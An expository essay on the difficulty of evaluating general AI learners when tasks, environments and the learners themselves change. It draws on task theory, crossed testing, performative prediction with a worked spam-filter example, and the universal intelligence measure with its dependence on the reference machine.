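# Why general intelligence is harder to evaluate than narrow systems when learners and environments both change

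## Narrow systems, general systems and what a test measures

In artificial intelligence (AI), evaluation means obtaining information about a system by systematically observing its behaviour. Researchers have mostly done this by picking a task, such as playing chess or translating a text, and measuring how well a program performs it. This method suits a narrow system, which designers build for one task or a small, known set of tasks. A general system is harder to test. Its designers want it to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones they did not foresee, so it has to learn. Learning changes the system, and the tasks and surroundings it meets may change as well.

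In 2016, before they had any general systems to test, a group around Kristinn Thórisson and Jordi Bieger at Reykjavik University, and separately José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, argued that such systems need different tests from narrow ones. Large language models have since made this a practical question. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that people use the same kind of model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming, although its developers did not build it for any one of these tasks.

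### Tasks, environments and learners

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016). An environment consists of the objects that a system can affect or be affected by, and the rules by which they change. A task is a problem that somebody assigns to the system, defined by states of the world to reach or keep and states to avoid. For example, a kitchen is an environment that contains plates and water, and one of its rules is that a dropped plate breaks. Washing the dishes is a task in that environment. The state to reach is clean plates in the rack, and a state to avoid is broken plates. A task and its environment together form a task-environment. Changing either one creates a new task-environment, such as washing the dishes in a different kitchen or cooking a meal in the first kitchen.

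The tester also has to convey the task to the system. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues note in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that a planning program usually receives the goal at the start, while most reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) get only occasional hints, in the form of a value for their current state.

The system under test has two parts, a body and a controller. The body is its sensors and means of acting, physical or virtual. The controller decides and learns, and Bieger and colleagues include in it everything that changes as the system adapts, such as memories, skills and ways of reasoning. A learner is a system under test whose knowledge or behaviour changes with experience. Thórisson and colleagues group the body with the task-environment and keep the controller separate, because sensors and actuators limit what any controller could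 achieve in that environment, however clever.

This line is harder to draw for language models. A model takes a test through a harness, the software that supplies its memory, its tools and its way of acting. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and a bare model would perform differently from the one people use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person grew more intelligent on picking up a calculator. On Bieger and colleagues' definition, the memories that a harness stores would belong to the controller, while its tools look more like part of a body.

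### How engineers test an aeroplane

Thórisson and colleagues take their model of good testing from aeronautics. Suppose a new aircraft has to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours. Engineers use physics to turn that task into design requirements, then run simulations that vary air pressure, wind speed, turbulence, rain, runway length and distance. They know how a change in the environment, such as wind speed, or in the task, such as the angle of descent, affects an aircraft, so they can interpret the resulting change in its behaviour. The tests cover both comfortable conditions and the extremes of the aircraft's required operating range. Once the aircraft is in service, the same knowledge can be used to decide, for instance, whether it can carry a given cargo over a given distance in the forecast weather.

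This works because the engineers know the limits of the range of conditions and have a theory that relates one condition to another. Tests of narrow AI systems usually have known limits but no such theory. Thórisson and colleagues complain that nobody can properly compare a result in a board game with a result in question answering, since there is no theory of how the two tasks differ.

A tester can learn a good deal about a system just by knowing the range of inputs it will receive. Take a program that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Its developers train it on some past cases, hold back others, and compare its predictions for the held-back cases with what happened. Wang and colleagues explain why regulators came to rely on tests like this. The target is self-evident, because it is what the developers trained the program to predict. The scope is limited, because the program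 will only receive loan applications. And a second evaluator with the same data and metric can reproduce the result.

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes such a test as a formula. Let M be the set of problems that make up the application, R(π, μ) the result of system π on problem μ, and p(μ) the weight of that problem, for instance how often it comes up. Results may vary from one attempt to the next, so the formula uses the expected result E. Average performance is then

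Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every μ in M.

Suppose a program for reading addresses gets 99% of printed ones right and 60% of handwritten ones. If nine letters in ten have printed addresses, its average is about 95%. If the post is half handwritten, the average drops to about 80%, with no change in the program at all. The score belongs to the program and the mix of problems together. For a narrow system this does little harm, because the people who commission it can find out what the mix is. (They can also cheat. Hernández-Orallo notes that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own method, which turns an average into something closer to a best case.)

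### Tasks that nobody listed

With a general system, the tester does not know M, let alone p. Bieger and colleagues conclude from this that the system needs to learn. Designers cannot prepare the right response to a situation they cannot foresee, so the system has to work one out from experience.

A designer can make a system handle several tasks without learning by bundling many narrow programs together. Hernández-Orallo calls this the "big-switch approach" and gives the example of a robot that recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program. The robot can play both games, but it has no program for a game that its makers did not include.

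Some competitions have tried to make this kind of specialisation difficult. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, entrants receive the rules of a game only when play is about to start, which rules out a program written for chess alone. But Hernández-Orallo observes that the generality it rewards is limited, because many good players in that competition would be helpless at the video games of the Arcade Learning Environment, another test of the period, and vice versa.

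Wang and colleagues find that present-day general-purpose models lack the three advantages of narrow testing. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words, but evaluators want to measure broad capabilities such as reasoning. They do this with collections of questions, often multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues describe the link between these questions and any particular job as "often quite tenuous". The questions tend not to resemble what people use the models for, and further training or a different wording of the request can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

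### Testing a task and testing an ability

Hernández-Orallo argues that specialised systems require task-oriented evaluation and general systems require ability-oriented evaluation. He defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that helps it perform well across many information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving well. He calls tasks instruments and abilities constructs. A tester can observe a system driving a car, but has to infer its spatial ability from its performance on several tasks that need it.

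Inferring general ability from a test score can go badly wrong. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took a dozen IQ tests and averaged about 96, within the normal human range. It used separate routines for kinds of question they had already seen, and they insisted that it was not intelligent. People who score well on such questions tend to do well at much else, but psychologists established that link by testing people, and it may not hold for a program. Hernández-Orallo similarly remarks that it would be fair to say the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, since so much of the machine's knowledge was theirs.

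Ability testing is also harder because it does not start from a clearly defined task. Evaluators have to decide what the ability is and then find exercises that represent it. In 2016, Hernández-Orallo considered the whole approach to be at a very early stage.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test a system on a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and report what share of those people the system outperforms. This gives a profile with ten entries. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a small example of how a profile could be used. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new problem demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. One should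 expect the system to fail because the second demand exceeds its second ability. An average score does not support this kind of prediction or explanation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but one cannot predict from that score which problems it will get wrong, even if one of them is very easy and another very hard.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) disputes the idea that evaluators should look for something behind performance. It argues that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it fail to predict how well language models do practical work such as summarising or coding. It proposes measuring generality directly, as the breadth and reliability of performance across many tasks. This is a good objection to puzzle tests that claim to capture intelligence in one number, but it is less clear that it removes the need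 for the concept of abilities. Performance on a hundred tasks is evidence about another task only if the new task has something in common with them, and an ability is a hypothesis about what that is. The hypothesis should be judged by how well it predicts results, which is the standard the paper applies to intelligence tests.

### Three reasons to test

Bieger and colleagues distinguish three purposes of evaluation. An evaluator may want to know whether a system performs well enough at something, what its strengths and weaknesses are, or how it will behave in situations that have not come up yet.

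The first purpose still applies to general systems. A general system may have to learn a particular job, and a test on that job is then the right way to track its training. Burnell and colleagues say their own profiles are no substitute for testing a system on the work it is intended to do.

Developers look at strengths and weaknesses to learn what to improve, teachers to learn which methods will work, and adversaries to learn where to attack. A single total is of little use to any of them. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Lee breaks the scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a programmer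 who went by the total would have picked the weaker model for the job.

Prediction is the hard part of testing a general learner. Engineers can predict how the aircraft will fly tomorrow because the flight will stay within a range they have explored and the aircraft will be much the same machine. A general learner's users will put it into situations that its testers did not know about, so the testers cannot check whether the situations they sampled were representative. They also cannot test every situation, because the number of possible combinations explodes when the system and its environment are both complex. By the time a new situation arrives, the system may have learned more since the test, so even a perfect record of its past behaviour would describe an earlier state of it.

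A system may also score well for the wrong reasons. Bieger and colleagues cite neural networks that in some cases recognised images about as well as people but were easily fooled by nonsense pictures or slight departures from the training data, a weakness that ordinary test results did not reveal. They see more at stake than accuracy with a general system, because people want it to change its behaviour when circumstances change and to keep the core of its values. A test of present performance does not show whether it will do either.

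The difficulty remains for systems newer than those Bieger and colleagues considered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of existing tests to reflect reliably how systems perform in real-world settings. Epoch AI found such a gap when it gave six recent models the kind of work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and a different employer might have found a different gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some general reasons to expect one: benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, they tend to keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train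 models specifically to do well on them.

Sometimes an operator can avoid having to predict a system's behavior by keeping it to situations like the ones in the tests, which amounts to using a general system as a narrow one. Where that is impossible or defeats the point of having the system, Bieger and colleagues ask for evidence that it degrades gracefully, a more modest demand than a forecast of what it will do. This means that it notices when things go wrong, asks for help or goes back to a safer situation, and in time learns to perform well again.

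## Why a score is hard to interpret when task, environment and learner all change

A score records how one system did on one task in one environment, and Thórisson and colleagues point out that all three may be changing. Somebody can alter the task. The environment can change on its own while the system works. The system changes too, because the tasks and environments it encounters affect its perception, memory and goals. Suppose a household robot needs ten minutes to wash the dishes in March and seven in June. It may have learned to work faster, its owners may have installed a better tap, or they may have stopped giving it the pans.

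To find out whether the task, the environment or the learner caused a difference in scores, an experimenter would vary one and hold the other two fixed. To compare two robots, she would give both the same dishes in the same kitchen. Otherwise, she could not reliably attribute the difference to the robots. This standard method is harder to apply to learners because they can learn from the test itself. A robot that washes the same dishes again to confirm the first result may do better because it has practised. The experimenter needs a copy of its controller from before the test, or some way to undo what it learned from the test.

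### The case against one standard test

Thórisson and colleagues reject the idea of making comparisons fair by giving every system the same unmodified set of tests, so that task and environment stay constant. They call it "clearly an impossibility" for a test to be one that every system can take and that also distinguishes between any two systems. They do not prove this, but the difficulty is easy to illustrate. A program that receives chess positions as text cannot take a test that involves pouring water, and two advanced systems will probably both get full marks on a test easy enough to separate two early prototypes.

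They add that a standard test would not last even if everyone adopted it today. Systems would outgrow it, and developers would build specialized programs that did well on it and little else, like the short program that scored 96 on IQ tests.

Bieger and colleagues also call the search for a single test or standard battery "futile", partly because researchers do not agree on what features an adaptive system should have or what it is for. They complain that most proposals since the Turing test have measured a system at one point in time. Such a test leaves out adaptation, which distinguishes these systems from others. However, they allow that a battery can sometimes answer a particular question about a particular set of systems, as a standardised exam does. This concession is important today because most language models can read the same questions and write answers, so finding a test they can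 all take is a much smaller problem than it looked in 2016. Models can still outgrow the test, and developers can still train for it.

Thórisson and colleagues prefer to give each system tests suited to it and compare the results using known relations between the tasks. That would require a theory of tasks, which they did not yet have.

### Filling in the missing scores

Suppose last year's learner scored 60% in last year's environment, and this year's learner scores 60% on the same task in this year's environment. If nobody tested either learner in the other's environment, we can't tell from the equal scores whether the learners are equally capable, because one environment may be harder than the other.

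| | Last year's environment | This year's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's learner | 60% | ? |
| This year's learner | ? | 60% |

Suppose someone runs the missing tests, and the old learner scores 40% in the new environment while the new learner scores 80% in the old one. Then the new environment is harder and the new learner is better, by 20 points each, and the two changes cancelled out. If both missing scores are 60% instead, neither change affected performance. The two original scores are equally consistent with both results.

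Both missing scores could also be 40%, in which case each learner does well in its own environment and badly in the other. The new learner then beats the old one by 20 points in this year's environment but loses to it by 20 in last year's. This could happen if the new learner had picked up habits suited to the new environment and forgotten those suited to the old. Whether the learner has improved depends on which environment matters, and somebody has to decide that.

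If the task has changed as well, there are eight combinations of old and new, and the evaluator has seen two of them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has carried out part of a crossed test like this. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When it introduced new tasks and new testing software, it used them to re-estimate older models' horizons. Several estimates fell even though the models had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If METR had compared new models' results on the new tests with old models' results on the old ones, it would have confused a change in the models with a change in the test. Because the tasks and the software changed together, the two trends alone do not show which of them moved the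 estimates. The comparison is also limited because METR re-estimated fewer models than it had originally measured.

To run a crossed test, an evaluator needs working copies of the old environment and the old learner, including the learner's memories and harness. She must also prevent the learner from learning during the tests, or discard the copy afterwards. Bieger and colleagues note that evaluators can reset and adjust the system and its surroundings at will in the laboratory, but not outside it. An evaluator can store a simulator or a set of exam questions, but can't restore a company's customers as they were last year.

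Stored data are a partial substitute. An engineer can run this year's spam filter on last year's mail, but the spammers who wrote that mail were trying to get past last year's filter and cannot respond to the new one. The test shows how well the new filter handles the old mail, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the company had installed that filter a year earlier.

### How the world changes around a deployed learner

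Thórisson and colleagues describe an environment that may act independently of the system. In the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) give a longer list of changes that a reinforcement learner faces once people start using it.

Some changes come from the learner's own actions. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like, and each time the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver to a rider, the driver moves, which changes which matches are possible next. Other changes have outside causes, such as the seasons, the market, new regulations or wear in a machine. People can also change the goal, for instance when a company's priorities shift or a safety requirement becomes stricter. Finally, the learner runs into situations that its training did not cover, so its score can drop even when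 the task, the environment's rules and the learner have all stayed the same.

Behdin and colleagues use a mathematical description in which the environment's next response depends on the whole history of actions and observations. Because that history only grows, an agent can never return to an earlier one. In strict terms, this is why crossed tests are difficult outside the laboratory. The old environment included a shorter history, which testers cannot restore.

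A score is hardest to attribute when the learner's own actions affect the environment. An experimenter who swaps one learner for another may change the environment too, even while trying to keep everything else fixed.

### When the data depend on the system

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this effect in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

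Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictive model, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard learning theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises when people use the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

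The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model changes both its answers and the cases it has to answer.

An invented spam filter works this way. It scores each message for sales language and blocks everything above a cut-off. Ordinary messages score 2 on average, and their writers ignore the filter. Spammers tone down their messages when the filter is strict, so with a cut-off of t, spam scores 4 + 0.4t on average. Half of all mail is spam, and scores for each kind of mail follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the best cut-off for any batch of mail is halfway between the two averages.

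The cut-off starts at 10, which blocks almost nothing, and spam averages 8. The engineers collect this mail, move the cut-off to 5, and repeat the procedure with the mail that arrives next.

| Cut-off | Errors on mail like that used to set it | Errors after spammers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 3.8 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 3.75 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The filter with a cut-off of 5 looks nearly perfect in testing but makes about sixty times as many errors in use (eighty times if calculated from the rounded figures). The errors increased because spammers reacted to the filter by lowering their average to 6. The filter itself had not changed, and it had been tested correctly on fresh mail of the right kind.

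After a few more rounds the cut-off settles at 3.75 and the spam average at 5.5. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. The model is the best one for the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The test result now matches the result in use. But the mail is harder to sort than it was at the start, so the final filter makes more errors than the first one did in its test. An engineer who looked only at test scores would see the error rate rise in every round, from 0.1% to 4.0%, even though the filter in use was far better than it had been after the first update.

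The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it may not be the stable one. In the example, its cut-off is about 3.93, more lenient than the stable model's, because spammers who face a more lenient filter disguise their messages less. The difference here is tiny, but engineers who started from the optimal cut-off and retrained in the usual way would move away from it.

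The two columns of errors correspond to different parts of a table that pairs every filter with the mail each filter brings about. The left-hand column shows how each filter does on mail that the previous filter brought about, which Perdomo and colleagues call decoupled performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, draws a surface showing the risk of every model on the data distribution that each model brings about. Real deployments lie on the surface's diagonal, where people have reacted to the same model that makes the predictions. A test on previously collected data usually gives a point off the diagonal.

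### When retraining settles down

In the example, spammers move their average by 0.4 for every unit that the cut-off moves, and the engineers then move the cut-off by half that amount, so each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that each round multiplies this distance by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, β how sharply the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point; otherwise it may never converge.

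A very small example shows how retraining can fail. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. Each new model perfectly fits its training data but is as wrong as possible once people use it. Predicting ½ would be best, but retraining never produces that prediction.

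Simulations show both kinds of behaviour in less artificial settings. Perdomo and colleagues took financial records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset and let the simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, but diverged when they could adjust a lot. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, simulated a spam filter in which, as in the example above, only the spammers react. Full retraining swung back and forth between two filters, both clearly worse than what gentler methods found. In another of their simulations, the loss at the stable point was more than ten times the lowest achievable. The researchers chose how people would react in all of these cases, so the results show what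 feedback can do, but not how strong it is in any real bank or mail system.

A reaction can also make a useful system look inaccurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. Each pupil who graduates because of the help makes a prediction wrong and lowers the system's measured accuracy.

Similar loops can arise in training language models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points to systems in which the current model helps generate and select the data for its own further training, so an update changes both the model and the data it will learn from next. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model, which may, for instance, lose part of the range of the original data. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*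 (2023) describes a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

### Separating reaction from drift

The basic theory assumes that the map from models to data never changes, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. An evaluator who sees the data shift after an update can therefore test whether the model caused it by putting the old one back for a while. If the data return to their old distribution, the model was probably the cause; otherwise, something else has changed too.

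In practice, an environment is likely to change both independently of the learner and in response to it. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* collected evidence from real mail of the early 2000s. In one user's month-long trial, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Topics came and went for reasons unrelated to filters. In April 2003, for example, many messages advertised playing cards showing wanted Iraqis. Spammers also responded to filters by putting stray punctuation inside words or adding ordinary English words to confuse statistical methods.

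Fawcett warns that even a change in the proportion of spam can reverse a comparison between filters. In an invented example, filter A catches 95% of spam and lets through 90% of ordinary mail, while filter B catches 85% and lets through 99%. If 80% of mail is spam, A is right 94% of the time and B 88%. If 40% is spam, A is right 92% of the time and B 93%. A company that tested A in one month and B in another, when the proportion of spam was different, could easily pick the wrong one.

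Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside drift to the theory. In their model, the data in round t come from a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a part that changes for outside reasons and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The stable point now moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total loss from retraining, compared with using the stable model in every round, is at most a constant plus a term proportional to how far the stable point travels. Retraining on the latest data thus works under mild drift and may fail when outside conditions jump about. A large outside part has one advantage: it weakens the feedback, so retraining can cope with a stronger reaction in the part that remains.

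The effects of task, environment and learner on a score are harder to separate when the environment's behavior depends on its history. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) simulates spammers who are penalized both for departing from their original message and for departing from its current form. The second penalty makes them adapt gradually, so the mail that a filter receives depends on which filters came before it. Restoring an old filter would not immediately restore the mail it used to receive. If those reacting to a system are also learners, as in populations of programs that evolve against each other, they may never return to their earlier state.

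### Freezing the system before the test

An engineer might answer that most of this can be avoided by stopping the system from learning, testing it thoroughly and deploying exactly what was tested. Behdin and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that fixed systems are safer because people can catalogue their failures in advance.

Freezing the learner does help, because it holds one of the three changing things constant, and a crossed test would be impossible without frozen copies. Freezing may be enough if the system has nothing left to learn. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve its results.

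However, a system's surroundings can change even when the system is frozen. The invented filter kept its cut-off of 5 while its error rate rose from 0.1% to 8.0%. Behdin and colleagues simulate a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stopped learning after training eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They built the simulation to make this point, but real machines do wear out.

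Engineers usually deal with the decline by retraining the system from time to time. Performance then falls between updates and jumps back up at each one, so a test soon after an update will overstate the system's average performance. Each update also creates a new system, to which the old test results may not apply.

A test of a frozen copy also omits the ability to learn unfamiliar jobs, which may be the main reason people value a general system. It isn't obvious what freezing a language model means. A developer can fix the model's parameters while the harness keeps adding to its memory. Since those memories belong to the controller, the learner is still changing. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the text in a model's context can in principle count as continual learning.

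Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed systems are not a viable safer alternative, because they either degrade or need people to step in. That is a good argument against trusting a fixed system indefinitely, but it does not show that a system that keeps learning is safer or that anyone can test it adequately. Their argument applies only where a trustworthy reward signal remains available after deployment, and a faulty sensor could corrupt what the system learns. They advise engineers to keep testing after deployment, have a fallback ready and introduce artificial changes during development to see how the system copes.

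An evaluator could track how a learner changes by saving a frozen copy every month and giving all the copies the same tasks, without letting the results feed back into the live system. To test how well the learner learns, she would have to unfreeze some copies and give them something new to learn.

### Giving up the fixed set of tasks

Dhar and colleagues accept that no fixed set of tasks will stay representative, but do not think evaluation needs one. They call the belief in such a set "stability" and contrast it with generality, which they define as average performance over a distribution of tasks Q, much like Hernández-Orallo's weighted average. A stability-based test would instead combine the results on a fixed subset of the tasks. They illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots to play sports. One engineer assumes that the relevant sports are handball and badminton, and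 the resulting robot fails at polo. Another trains a robot for performance across all three sports, and it can play them all.

This is a fair warning about fixed benchmarks, but the example makes generality look easier than it is. The second engineer's distribution already included polo. If the robots had to swim next, she would be in the same position as her colleague was with polo.

Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the evaluation. New tasks can then be added as people find new uses for a system, but this brings back the problem of the two 60% scores. If last year's sample came from one distribution and this year's comes from another, a change in the average may be due to the model or to the tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in estimating the average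 over Q by a factor of about √n, but a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity if Q has changed.

They have another proposal that might. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the model's average success at each level. Two models with the same overall average can have very different curves, for instance if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on some trivial ones. They then measure generality by how narrowly a model's success is spread along the difficulty scale, and argue that such measures are stable when the distribution of tasks shifts.

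Plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty helps with some changes in the test. If this year's sample contains more hard tasks than last year's, the overall average will fall but the curve can stay where it was. The curve can still move if the mix of task types changes, because each point is an average over the tasks at that level of difficulty. Suppose a model solves 90% of the geometry problems at some level and 30% of the navigation problems. With equal numbers of each, its success rate at that level is 60%. If three quarters of the problems are about navigation the following year, the rate is 45%, although the model and the difficulty are the same. The method also needs a difficulty scale that keeps its meaning from one year to the next, which is a separate statistical problem.

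An evaluator can do without a permanent list of tasks if something else stays fixed. One simple option is to keep an old model and run it on every new sample of tasks. If its score falls from 60% to 45%, the new sample is harder for that model, and a new model that scores 60% on it has done better than the old one did.

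## Measures that average over many environments

An evaluator could hold fixed the set of all possible environments instead of keeping an old model for comparison. If the set contains everything a learner could meet, no new task can fall outside it, and nobody has to work out how tasks differ. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases a definition of general ability on this idea.

### Universal intelligence

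Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the same history. Since the rewards define the goal, μ corresponds to what Thórisson and colleagues call a task-environment.

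V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The total can never exceed 1, so when an environment gives most of its reward early, agents that learn fast score higher. E contains every environment whose total reward stays within this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

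The formula closely resembles Hernández-Orallo's weighted average of results, with all computable environments as the set of problems and 2^(−K(μ)) as the weight of each. Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58.

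Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment with intricate rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one.

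The agent may learn during the test, since its actions can depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment may adapt too. The spammers in the earlier example could be part of μ, and two filters would then face the same μ even if their cut-offs led to different mail. The set of environments, their weights, the rule that governs each one, and the agent's rule for learning all stay fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, therefore advises comparing learning algorithms on this measure by their average score over a lifetime. A trained language model has already had part of its lifetime, so the paper would compare it only with an agent that had received the same training data.

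The agent starts each environment in the sum with an empty history, so it gets no credit for carrying a skill from one environment to the next. A long series of different tasks can count as a single environment, in which transfer and retention would matter, but a complicated series would have little weight.

### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, each with two buttons. "Button" rewards pressing the left button and gives most of its reward in the first few turns. "Alternation" rewards switching between the two buttons. "Pattern" rewards reproducing a long sequence of presses and gives its reward late. An agent called Hasty quickly settles on a habit, while another called Patient explores for a long time first.

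| Environment | Hasty's reward | Patient's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Alternation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Pattern | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On machine A, the shortest programs for the three environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Hasty scores 0.9/2 + 0.4/4 + 0.1/8, or about 0.56, and Patient scores 0.39. Machine B has a built-in instruction for the long sequence, so the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits. Hasty now scores 0.26 and Patient 0.61, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

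Real programming languages differ in similar ways. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

Switching reference machines can change an environment's weight by a large but bounded factor. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so the switch adds at most the interpreter's length to an environment's complexity. An interpreter of c bits can therefore change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. A factor of 4 was enough to reverse the ranking of Hasty and Patient, and an interpreter of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent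 agents and simple machines.

The weights also make the score depend mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine it, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A system could therefore handle every complicated job its users care about and raise its score very little.

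### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

A measure must weight some problems more than others to distinguish between learning methods. The no-free-lunch theorems show that when all problems are weighted equally, no method of learning is better than any other.

Suppose an unknown function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, and all eight possible functions are equally likely. A learner sees the values for two inputs and predicts the third. Whatever values the learner has seen, exactly two functions fit them, one that assigns 0 to the third input and one that assigns 1. Every method of prediction is therefore right half the time.

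Now suppose that 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six functions 1/12 each. A learner that expects two equal values to be followed by a third equal value is right two thirds of the time overall, while one that expects the opposite is right one third of the time. Learning helps here because the probabilities favour regular functions.

David Wolpert, who published the original theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they average uniformly over problems and count performance only on cases the learner has not yet seen. The versions for learning from examples also put conditions on how errors are scored. In optimisation, an algorithm searches for an input with a good value. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of functions, all optimisation algorithms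 perform equally on average if and only if every function is equally likely and shuffling a function's values among its inputs always produces another function in the set. They add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, because it does not weight environments uniformly. That is correct, but it doesn't show that their weights are the right ones. Wolpert makes the same point about attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity. These attempts assume a preference for short programs. Some algorithms do better under that assumption, which is consistent with the theorems. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems, so knowing only that the distribution isn't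 uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm.

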